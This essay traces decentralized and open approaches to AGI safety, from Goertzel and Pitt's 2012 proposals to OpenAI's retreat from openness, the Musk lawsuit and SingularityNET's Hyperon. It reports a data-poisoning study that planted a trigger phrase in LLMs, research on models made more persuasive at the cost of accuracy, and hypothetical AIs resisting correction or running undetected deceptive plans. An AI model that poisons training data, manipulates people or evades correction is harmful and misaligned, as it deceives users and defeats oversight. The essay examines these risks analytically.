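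A few people can also deliberately change what a model learns. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added 250 documents to the training data of several models to make them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The same number worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Gibberish is harmless, and harmful values may be harder to instill. Still, Goertzel and Pitt had hoped that a big network would be safe if most of its members behaved well, and in this experiment a tiny minority of the documents was enough to change the models' behavior.

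### From an average to a blend

Someone also has to turn millions of conflicting opinions into one set of goals. Goertzel made his first attempt in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010). He treated each person as having a set of goals and beliefs, since what people want depends on what they think is true. A program would then search for a new set that did well on four measures:

- logical consistency
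- compactness
- average similarity to the sets that people actually hold
- the evidence for its beliefs

Goertzel acknowledged that this left many choices open, including how to take the average. Let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be the similarity of a proposed set to the views of each of *n* people, on a scale from 0 to 1. A general formula for the average is

((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where the designer picks *p*. Suppose that proposal A scores 0.9 with nine people and 0.1 with a tenth, while proposal B scores 0.75 with all ten. With *p* = 1, the ordinary average, A wins by 0.82 to 0.75. With *p* = −1, which gives low scores more influence, B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The choice of *p* looks technical, but it decides how far a majority may override a minority. Goertzel called such open choices "a feature not a bug" and expected different groups to argue about them.

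By 2012, Goertzel and Pitt preferred the name "coherent blended volition", because readers had taken the earlier name to mean a simple average of people's views. A blend combines the most essential parts of several views into something new and coherent. Everyone involved must agree that it contains enough of what matters to them. People would work out the blend among themselves, using suitable online tools.

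Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, by contrast, gives this work to a very capable program, which predicts what wiser versions of people would want. In his example, Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to stop hating, so the extrapolation leaves out the murder. Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* replaces the murder with a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie, but the program concludes that he doesn't really want to, because she reminds him of his mother. Goertzel thought most people would distrust a machine that overruled them like this, and that discovering one's own mistakes was part of being human. Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that everyone's extrapolated wishes would converge, or that people would recognize the result as their own.

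The marriage example is a good objection to a machine that runs individual lives, though Yudkowsky could reply that people who knew more would probably want to make their own mistakes. Extrapolation also has an advantage over blending, since it might correct an error that nearly everyone shares. A blend of opinions from a society that accepted slavery might well have kept slavery, especially if nobody had consulted the slaves. Like extrapolation, blending may fail to converge, because a stubborn group can hold out for more if everyone must agree that the blend contains enough of their own view.

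Blended volition also solves only part of the problem. In 2010 Goertzel had treated choosing an AGI's goals as separate from making it pursue them rationally and keeping them stable as it changes. Even if all of humanity agreed on a set of values, an AGI might misunderstand or drift away from them.

### Getting opponents to talk

Goertzel and Pitt thought the Internet of 2012 was poorly suited to blending. People mostly talked to those who shared their interests, messages were too short for hard subjects, and search engines showed people what they already liked. The sixth way required long exchanges, including some about feelings, between people who would not normally meet.

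Their model was a method that Adam Kahane describes in *Solving Tough Problems* (2004) and that was used in South Africa during the transition from apartheid. Opponents imagine several possible futures together in great detail. They get to know each other, and concrete situations distract them from the slogans that divide them. Sometimes they find an option that neither side would have thought of alone.

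Discussion in a room works for a small group, but Goertzel and Pitt needed a method that would work for the whole world. They suggested that an AGI could moderate the discussions or run a version of the Delphi method, in which experts submit opinions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's views and then reconsider their own. An AGI could summarize far more submissions than a human facilitator could, and choose participants who disagreed. It could also use a profile of each person's beliefs to settle routine questions, and consult people directly on contentious ones.

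People were supposed to agree on values before giving them to a powerful AGI, but now they need an AGI to help them agree. Whoever summarizes a debate can influence its result by choosing what to leave out. A weaker system would reduce this risk, and language models have proved capable enough to mediate, though they are not the kind of AGI the two men had in mind.

### Experiments with public values

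In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, and the researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution. It overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

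This shows that a company can train a model on rules from the public without making it less useful. But the method selected statements that different groups already supported and dropped those that divided them, so it found only where their views overlapped. A blend requires people to work through their disagreements and perhaps change their minds.

OpenAI tried a different method in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers on contested subjects, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some of its rules and declined to change others. The public had influence, but OpenAI kept the final decision. Nobody outside the company had the right to reject the result, which Goertzel and Pitt's blend would require.

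The closest test of AI as a mediator used the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. The members ranked the drafts and criticized the winner, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also incorporated minority criticisms.

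A preference of 56 percent is modest, but the machine can work with many groups at once, which human mediators can't easily do. However, the participants didn't talk to each other, so they couldn't form the personal bonds that Goertzel and Pitt considered important. The experiment also measured only whether people endorsed a statement, and it is easier to get people to endorse a statement than to live by it when that requires sacrifice.

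In a larger project in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted online on about 4,000 ideas for the future of their area, and Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarize the results. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. Neighbours may agree on roads and restaurants more easily than the world agrees on what a superintelligence should do. Still, the project shows that a fairly large share of a community will take part, and that its members may be less divided than they think.

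### When people become the slow part

Goertzel and Pitt granted that AGI would eventually outgrow any system that included humans, but its connection to people is likely to weaken well before then. Suppose an AGI needs nine hours of computing and one hour of human advice to finish a task. Leaving people out would save only a tenth of the time. If the computing becomes a hundred times faster, the task takes 1.09 hours, nearly all of it spent waiting for people, and leaving them out would make the work about twelve times faster.

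Goertzel described much the same choice in H+ Magazine. AIs that stayed linked to humans would advance at a relatively modest pace, while detached ones would develop at a speed and in a direction that ordinary people couldn't comprehend. He saw no clear reason why detached AIs would have to destroy humanity. But an owner in a competitive market would have a strong reason to cut the link, and cutting it would remove the safety benefit just as the machine became most powerful.

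People who stay connected may also lose some of their independence. Heylighen told Goertzel that the global brain would give people as much freedom as they wanted, because they could always examine and reject its suggestions. Goertzel doubted this, since nobody has time to examine every influence. He thought a well-organized intelligence that steered people's unconscious choices would leave them less free than a chaotic environment does, even if they felt just as free. Heylighen did agree that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle, since outsiders can't tell whether Google or Amazon ranks an item highly because somebody paid for it.

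Conversational AI makes this worry more serious. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on conversations between 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Extra training made some models up to 51 percent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. If such a system moderated a global discussion, it could produce agreement by talking people into it, and the AGI would then receive values that another machine had helped to instil in them.

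A network can also pursue harmful goals without any deception. Hughes regards organizations as a form of greater-than-human intelligence because they have memories and intentions. A company can do damage that few of its employees would choose. Heylighen expected the global brain to take its goals largely from public demand, as markets do, but he acknowledged that markets neglect harms such as pollution unless governments intervene. He also argued that cultures share the same basic values, since all condemn murder and theft. But a machine couldn't determine from that agreement whether execution is murder, and Heylighen himself cited capital punishment as an issue on which nations disagree.

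When other global brain theorists asked whether the emerging system would be sane, Goertzel answered that its sanity was an engineering problem that good software could solve. But he worried early on that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest, and that people would build the profitable one.

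## OpenAI's founding and its retreat from openness

OpenAI's founders also worried about what the pursuit of profit would do to AI, so they made the organization a non-profit when they announced it on December 11, 2015. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to OpenAI (2015), donors had committed $1 billion, researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work, and the organization would share any patents with the world. OpenAI became the largest practical trial of the idea that AI is safer when many people have it.

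The founders wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and to spread "as broadly and evenly" as possible. Sources differ on how they qualified this. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the announcement for the Future of Life Institute on the day it was made, with the wording "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site says only "as possible", and a critic quoted it that way within a week, so the word "safely" may have disappeared almost immediately.

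### Many AIs against one

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview that Scott Alexander quoted at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower him if he were Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went off the rails or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk said they had debated the question quite a bit and thought that having many AIs was probably good.

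This argument works when the stronger side wins. It works less well when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose that a million people own a powerful AI and that one in 10,000 of them wants to do enormous harm, which makes 100 attackers. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past every defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰,

or about 63 percent. The other 999,900 owners help only if their AIs make that 1 percent smaller.

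Altman also told Levy that anyone who adapted OpenAI's work could keep the result private. A rich company could therefore take everything OpenAI published, add its own discoveries and computers, and give nothing back. Publishing on those terms would do little to prevent the concentration of power the founders feared.

### A resemblance to the 2012 proposals

Much of this sounds like Goertzel and Pitt, but the two groups relied on different safeguards.

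| Question | Goertzel and Pitt, 2012 | OpenAI's founders, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone stop AGI? | No, a ban would fail | "Almost definitely not", in Altman's words |
| Who shouldn't control it? | Any self-appointed elite | Google in particular, and any one company or person |
| Why be open? | Outsiders find flaws, and secrets leak anyway | Nobody gets a monopoly, and good researchers want to join |
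| Who restrains a bad AI? | Other AGIs with similar ethics | Other people's AIs |
| Where do its values come from? | Teaching, stable goals and public agreement | Mostly from whoever uses it |

The last two rows matter most. Goertzel and Pitt wanted machines that cared about ethics and would correct one another. Altman's AIs would do what their owners wanted, and he counted on most owners to be decent. His version has the advantage of needing no agreement about values. But it assumes that an AI will do what its owner wants, and Friendly AI was largely an attempt to solve the problem of getting an AI to do what people want. Many AIs running OpenAI's published code would also share the flaws in that code, just as the similar AGIs in Goertzel and Pitt's community would share flaws.

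There is no good evidence so far that the 2012 paper influenced OpenAI, despite the resemblance between them. According to Fortune (2023), Musk traced the founding to his conversations with Google co-founder Larry Page and wanted a counterweight to Google's power. The founders' messages, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, fit that account. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. The emails from the founding months don't mention Goertzel, Pitt or Hibbard.

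### Alexander's objection

Alexander published his essay six days after the announcement. He thought the founders were worrying about the wrong person in "Dr. Evil", a villain who would use a superintelligence to do harm. Dr. Evil could use a superintelligence only if someone had found a way to control it, and Alexander didn't think we could count on that.

He was more worried about a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests is faster. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join him and give him a big enough lead to finish testing. If he publishes his work as he goes, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download it and run it on a supercomputer.

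Alexander therefore thought sharing made sense only if takeoff was slow and AI was easy to control. A slow takeoff would allow many AIs of similar ability to exist and give people time to adjust them. Easy control would make misuse a greater danger than an AI nobody can direct. He doubted both conditions. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early hominids, he wrote, but only tens of thousands to get from hominids with spears to people with nuclear weapons, so the last stretch to human intelligence and beyond might be short. He also pointed out that Google Maps, after years of work by excellent engineers, still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff. Google can fix such errors, but a superhuman AI might resist being corrected.

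He also asked what exactly the founders feared. If one company slowly came to dominate AI, the government could break it up, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft. An AI that could overpower the American military before anyone reacted would require a fast takeoff, and in that case publishing the research would also help people who wanted to misuse it.

His argument comes down to a comparison. Suppose that sharing lowers the chance of an AI-backed tyranny by *a* and raises the chance of losing control of AI by *b*. If *T* and *L* measure how bad those outcomes would be, sharing is worthwhile when

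*aT* > *bL*.

If *a* is 10 percentage points and *b* is 1, sharing is better unless losing control is more than ten times as bad as tyranny. Alexander thought losing control was far worse. He imagined Larry Page ruling the world with a superintelligent adviser and found this tolerable compared with human extinction. But Page is a fairly mild example of a tyrant. A cruel ruler whom nobody could ever remove might be nearly as bad as extinction, in which case the founders' fear would deserve much more weight than Alexander gave it.

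His argument about competition was stronger. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another critical essay, argued that AI's values are probably harder to get right than its abilities, so anything that makes a team rush lowers the odds of a good outcome. OpenAI did later make its rivals rush, though more through its product ChatGPT than through anything it gave away.

Supporters of open models now have a better reply than Altman had in 2015. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports their argument that bad people will get open models regardless, so good people should have them for defence. Strong open models now come from China whatever OpenAI does, so a company that withholds its models protects the world less than it would if it were the only one building them.

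### From conditional openness to secrecy

The founders had never planned to release everything. In June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In November he privately told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Yet about three weeks later he made a much broader public promise, assuring Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

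On January 2, 2016, somebody sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that morning. He didn't dispute the essay's reasoning. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. OpenAI should therefore "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He added that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

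So Alexander had largely won the argument in private within about two weeks. Sutskever added that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted this email against Musk eight years later, but the quotation in its main text ended just before that remark.

The founders were a little more open about this with the press. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wrote in draft answers to a *Wired* fact checker that giving away research was best for now but might not be in the longer term, and that OpenAI would always give away the *benefits*. In an early mission statement, OpenAI likewise promised to distribute AGI's benefits as widely as possible, whereas in its announcement it had spoken of distributing AI itself. The new promise is much easier to keep, since a company can share the benefits while keeping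 complete control of the AI.

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to avoid work that would "unduly concentrate power", as Contrary Research notes. OpenAI also said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, while it shared more research on safety and policy. The retreat from openness was now official policy, though OpenAI had hardly begun to act on it.

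OpenAI's retreat from openness began in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI did not release another language model's weights for nearly six years, and Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* treats GPT-2 as a turning point.

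OpenAI also changed its structure in March 2019, when the non-profit set up a profit-making company under its control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In 2020 OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in a long paper but kept the weights private and sold access. Giansiracusa observed that Facebook offered the public an open alternative two years later.

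OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and this time withheld the science as well. The GPT-4 technical report gave no details of the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that sharing AI openly had been a mistake.

OpenAI then partly reversed this policy. Early in 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Altman answered a question about releasing weights by saying that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that some colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not the highest priority (Willison, 2025). In August OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it retrained a copy of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short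 of its threshold for high risk. OpenAI didn't release the training data and kept its best models closed.

OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. It had planned to free its business from the non-profit's control but dropped that plan in May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders, and it no longer capped investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the directors.

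### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had left OpenAI in February 2018. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, he had agreed that it needed a for-profit arm but wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the role of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever told him it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator", as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports. Musk called their message the final straw.

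Musk sued in a California court in February 2024, dropped the case that June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. The first complaint asked the court to make OpenAI continue sharing its research and technology with the public. By the time of the trial, in April and May 2026, the dispute had shifted to whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Musk, who had given $38 million, wanted Altman removed from the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm.

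The nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on May 18 and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Fortune, 2026).

The outcome is therefore very little evidence of whether OpenAI broke a promise. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, but as The Decoder points out, the jury answered only questions about timing. It also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality"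 and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, as Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports. Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

### Safety, cost or competition

OpenAI has defended its retreat on grounds of safety, cost and competition. All three played a part, but they explain different decisions.

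Safety best explains OpenAI's original plan to become less open. Sutskever argued for this on safety grounds in January 2016, when OpenAI had no product to protect and a year before it realized how much computing it would need. The staged release of GPT-2 also fits this explanation. OpenAI had nothing to sell, gave up some goodwill among researchers, and released the full model after the misuse it feared had not appeared.

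Cost is the best explanation for the profit-making company. The non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, a small fraction of the $1 billion announced. According to a later timeline from OpenAI, Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. A charity like OpenAI was unlikely to raise that much. Investors could supply it, but they would want something to sell, which is a strong reason to keep a model's weights private and a weaker reason to stop publishing the science.

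Competition explains why OpenAI withheld details about GPT-4. Learning how OpenAI trained the model could save a rival laboratory months, while knowing its number of parameters would not help a criminal make malware. Sutskever more or less confirmed this in the same interview, saying that competition was still a more important reason than safety, though he expected that to change. Competition also explains the timing of the 2025 release, since safeguards on open-weight models were as easy to remove before DeepSeek's success as after it.

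OpenAI's founders seem to have sincerely expected to close for safety's sake, which would have made it easy to close earlier and more completely when business required it. Safety may instead have been a convenient excuse throughout, and Sutskever's remark about recruitment gives this some support, because it shows that openness served OpenAI's interests while it lasted. This is less likely, though, because OpenAI would have had to start using the excuse when it had little to gain from it.

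OpenAI replies that it still shares AI widely, because hundreds of millions of people use its models, many of them for free. That is a considerable benefit, but it is not what Musk and Altman described to Levy. Without the weights, people who use ChatGPT can't inspect it, alter it or keep it running if OpenAI withdraws it, so the AIs they use could hardly restrain OpenAI's own.

### Whether a structure can bind its makers

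OpenAI stopped sharing its best work well before that work was powerful enough to test whether sharing makes AGI safer. Many AIs of similar ability now exist, as Altman hoped, but competition produced most of them, and a few companies control the best. OpenAI's history is much better evidence about whether an organization will stick to a structure it has chosen than about whether that structure would make AGI safer.

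The promise to publish was the weakest part, because OpenAI had only "strongly encouraged" its researchers to publish and never said who could object if they stopped. Even a donor who had given $38 million and could afford years of litigation didn't get a ruling on what the founders had promised him.

In November 2023 the non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but it couldn't run a laboratory without its employees, many of whom held shares that would be worth little if the company collapsed.

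The founding commitment to keep AGI out of any one person's control held up better. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders didn't think AGI "could be under the control of any one person", and in 2017 the other founders refused to give Musk control, although they badly needed his money. It helped that they would have lost power by breaking this commitment. In 2025 the attorneys general, who had legal authority over the charity and no shares in it, helped the non-profit keep its right to appoint the directors. How effective that right is will become clear only if the directors have to stop something profitable, as the board of 2023 tried to do.

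Goertzel and Pitt had warned against trusting any small group that claims to know what is best for everyone, and OpenAI's history supports their warning. An open-source project would have avoided some of these problems, because if its leaders changed their minds, other members could take the code and continue without them. But nobody could recall the code if it proved dangerous.

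## SingularityNET and other decentralized AGI ventures

Soon after OpenAI's founding, Goertzel noted on his website that it hadn't committed to open development for the long term. His next venture was meant to be harder to turn into a closed project, because nobody would own all of it. In 2017 he and several colleagues founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers sell the use of their AI programs for tokens, which are units of digital money. Who holds the tokens is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

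Goertzel had wanted something like this for decades. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, he recalls announcing in 1995, when he was too young to be eligible, that he would one day run for US president as a "decentralizationist". He already thought that central organizations with narrow goals should not control early AGIs.

### How a request passes through the marketplace

*An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrates the original plan with a customer who wants to find profanity in the news. Some articles are in foreign languages, so the job needs both a translation program and a profanity detector. Different developers could own the two programs, and one program could use the other for a fee.

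The documentation from SingularityNET describes the parts that handle such a job:

1. The developer publishes a listing in a public registry on the blockchain. According to SingularityNET's *Platform How Tos*, an early guide, it includes a description, a price per call and the address of the computer that runs the program.
2. The customer deposits tokens in an escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money, and opens a one-way payment channel to the developer.
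3. The customer sends the request to the developer's address. A small program called a daemon, which runs beside the AI, checks the payment and passes the request on.
4. The AI works out the answer on the developer's machine, and the daemon sends it back.

The blockchain therefore handles the listing and the payment, while the AI software runs on an ordinary computer that somebody owns. That owner can raise the price, replace the model or switch it off, and a customer who calls the same service tomorrow may get a different program. A dangerous service would be about as easy to stop as a website. Customers could stop paying for it, and a court or hosting company could shut down the machine, but deleting its listing would only make it harder to find.

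This fits a wider criticism of the field. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that Mafrur studied how AI tokens are used and found mostly an "illusion of decentralized AI". Most of the computation happened off the blockchain, and people held the tokens mainly to speculate. That is a little harsh on SingularityNET, since a market of separately owned programs is decentralized in one sense, though each program still has one owner with full control of it.

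The programs were also supposed to find and hire each other. SingularityNET has been developing AI-DSL, a language for describing a service's inputs, outputs and purpose so that other software can combine several services into one job. API Evangelist's *SingularityNET*, an outside profile of the marketplace, found documentation that a human can read but little that a machine or agent can use directly, which is far less than programs would need to hire each other.

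### Hyperon without an owner

Goertzel hopes to run a general intelligence called Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, on this network. Unlike an ordinary service, it would be a single AI spread across many people's machines. Each machine would hold part of the AI's memory, the Atomspace, and run programs in the MeTTa language. In the 2023 design, the other machines check a log of each program's run and keep copies of its state, so the system keeps working if a few machines fail.

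This could catch a broken machine or an operator who lies about a result, but not bad goals. If Hyperon formed a plan to deceive people and ran it without errors, every machine would confirm that it had run correctly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes a similar distinction: blockchain tools may help make the environment around an AI trustworthy, but they aren't necessarily the right tools for misbehaviour by the model itself.

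Hyperon doesn't need SingularityNET's network. Goertzel and his co-authors wrote that it could operate "perfectly well" on a conventional server farm. Because the code is open, a company or an army could run a private copy without the blockchain. Each user therefore chooses whether to decentralize, and the users who most need restraining have the least reason to do so.

The 2023 prototype of the shared memory held 300 million items on five servers, which tested storage but hardly tested a mind without an owner. In a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said that Hyperon's scalable infrastructure now basically worked and that his team was moving a couple of decades of prototypes onto it.

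The most practical result so far is OmegaClaw, an AI assistant with a lasting memory of what it has done and why. It can rewrite its own code, and at first it tried out changes on itself while running, but the team now has it test them on a clone. This puts into practice, on a small scale, the careful self-modification that Goertzel and Pitt recommended in 2012. The test mainly checks that the assistant still works, so a change that worsened its values but left it working well could pass. OmegaClaw also gets much of its ability from standard large language models, so it still depends on the kind of AI that Goertzel wants to replace.

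### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

In 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other blockchain projects: Fetch.ai, which makes software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which built a market for data. The three agreed to merge their tokens. CUDOS, a network that rents out computing power, joined later that year. When Shapira remarked that the token had already gone from "AGI" to "ASI", Goertzel admitted that creating a token called ASI is easier than building ASI itself.

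Ocean Protocol left the alliance in October 2025. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of converting tokens meant for its community into about 286 million of the alliance's tokens and moving most of them towards the market. Ocean denied any wrongdoing, and Fetch.ai sued. The alliance existed to prevent concentrated power, but if Sheikh's figure is right, one member controlled roughly a tenth of its tokens.

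The alliance carried on without Ocean. Its tokens were worth a total of $541 million at the time of the 2026 debate, and it planned to launch its own blockchain, ASI:Chain, around the end of the year. SingularityNET pays developers partly from a reserve of tokens, so a fall in the token price reduces what it can spend on research.

Goertzel also found that he needed more computing power and more people than the alliance could supply. He is setting up OpenBGI (BGI stands for beneficial general intelligence) with a for-profit and a non-profit part, as he thinks OpenAI should have been. He wants agreements between the two that stop the business from crushing the non-profit once AGI arrives. OpenAI's non-profit also had legal control of its business, so much will depend on whether anyone outside OpenBGI can enforce those agreements.

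### How much of the 2012 plan it delivers

The ventures follow several of Goertzel and Pitt's ideas closely, but what they provide falls short of the safety claims.

| Idea from 2012 | What the ventures provide | What they only assert |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | Anyone can read, copy and improve Hyperon and the marketplace software | Enough skilled people will look for flaws, and good values will survive copying |
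| Many agents | Separately owned services, so one failure needn't stop the rest | The agents will notice and correct a dangerous member |
| Broad participation | Developers can sell AI directly, and anyone can buy tokens | Control will be widely shared, and the AI's goals will be humane as a result |

Linus's law depends on many people examining the code, and OpenCog never had a large community to do so. Goertzel wrote in 2023 that "we have pretty much failed at the 'large community'", and he and his co-authors admitted that a small group had developed Hyperon in a "somewhat insular manner". On GitHub, where programmers share code, the most popular project listed by SingularityNET has 130 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 60 copies made by other users. These are crude measures, but they don't suggest that thousands of people are reading the code. The programs for sale needn't be open,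 since customers see only the answers.

The marketplace is even further from the society of AGIs that Goertzel and Pitt described, whose members could inspect one another's minds. Its planned reputation scores would help buyers choose the fastest, cheapest or best service, but a program could earn a high score for translation while its owner used it for fraud elsewhere.

### Goertzel against "everyone dies"

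Goertzel still thinks decentralization is the safer course. *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (October 2025) is his response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Goertzel accepts that nobody can rule out extinction, but he calls the leap from possible to near-certain extinction "a tremendous failure of imagination".

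He argues that certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. Mammals, for example, are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate. But raising young may alone explain mammals' compassion, and octopuses are intelligent but mostly solitary.

He argues that decentralization makes an AGI less likely to have narrow, destructive goals, because thousands or millions of people contribute to it. This is persuasive for goals that somebody chooses, since a dictator would find it harder to write his ambitions into a system that many people govern. But Yudkowsky mainly fears goals that nobody chose and that training produced by accident, and more contributors don't obviously make those less likely.

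When Shapira pressed Goertzel for his probability of doom, Goertzel answered "π percent" and said that nobody has a rational way to estimate it. He agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone. He expects human-level AGI around 2029 and a massive increase in its abilities within six to twelve months after that. The period in between worries him most because people will try to use the new systems for their own ends, and he would rather see many groups doing so than Trump, Xi and Putin each with a powerful AGI. In his 2024 Mindplex conversation with Brin, he called AGIs that hold one another accountable incredibly important in this period, though he was less sure that they would make sense after superintelligence.

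He admitted to Shapira that his mathematical argument for stable goals applies to a superintelligence that is already compassionate, but not to a system of barely human intelligence. He had also tried and failed to convince himself that a nasty AGI would turn kind. His argument therefore doesn't cover the months he considers most dangerous. Safety during those months would depend mostly on decentralization, and the network's many owners would have at most a year to notice a problem and agree on what to do.

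Shapira asked Goertzel whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could. Goertzel said yes, because he thinks his own group will reach AGI first and the speedup would only get it there sooner. Anyone who doubts that his group will be first has little reason to accept his answer.

His evidence for being ahead is thin. In *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, a 2025 podcast interview with Digital Disruption, he said the large companies were conservative because they earn more by improving what already works than by trying new kinds of AI. But he considered Google DeepMind the most likely of them to succeed, and he acknowledged that alternative approaches to AGI had so far produced only small demonstrations.

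In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel criticized Anthropic's safety plan for seeking the option of a verified pause and OpenAI's for seeking to keep the United States ahead while defences improve. He argued that a pause works only if AGI needs giant data centers that inspectors can find, and Hyperon is designed to run on scattered, ordinary hardware. If he is right, Hyperon would remove the best available means of enforcing a halt. He treats the loss of that means as a fact the world must accept, although his own project would help cause it.

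### The gap in computing power

The claim that AGI can do without giant data centers is still a forecast. Goertzel is relying partly on predictive coding, which trains different parts of a neural network separately and so would suit computers that are far apart. He said in 2025 that nobody had made predictive coding work at a huge scale.

Other groups have trained conventional language models over the Internet, so it is possible to measure how far they have got. A common estimate of the computing needed to train such a model is

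6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are here the small pieces of text that the model reads. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That comes to 6 × 10²² operations. In March 2026 the developers of Templar, a training network that pays contributors through the Bittensor blockchain, reported a model called Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 4.8 × 10²³, eight times as much.

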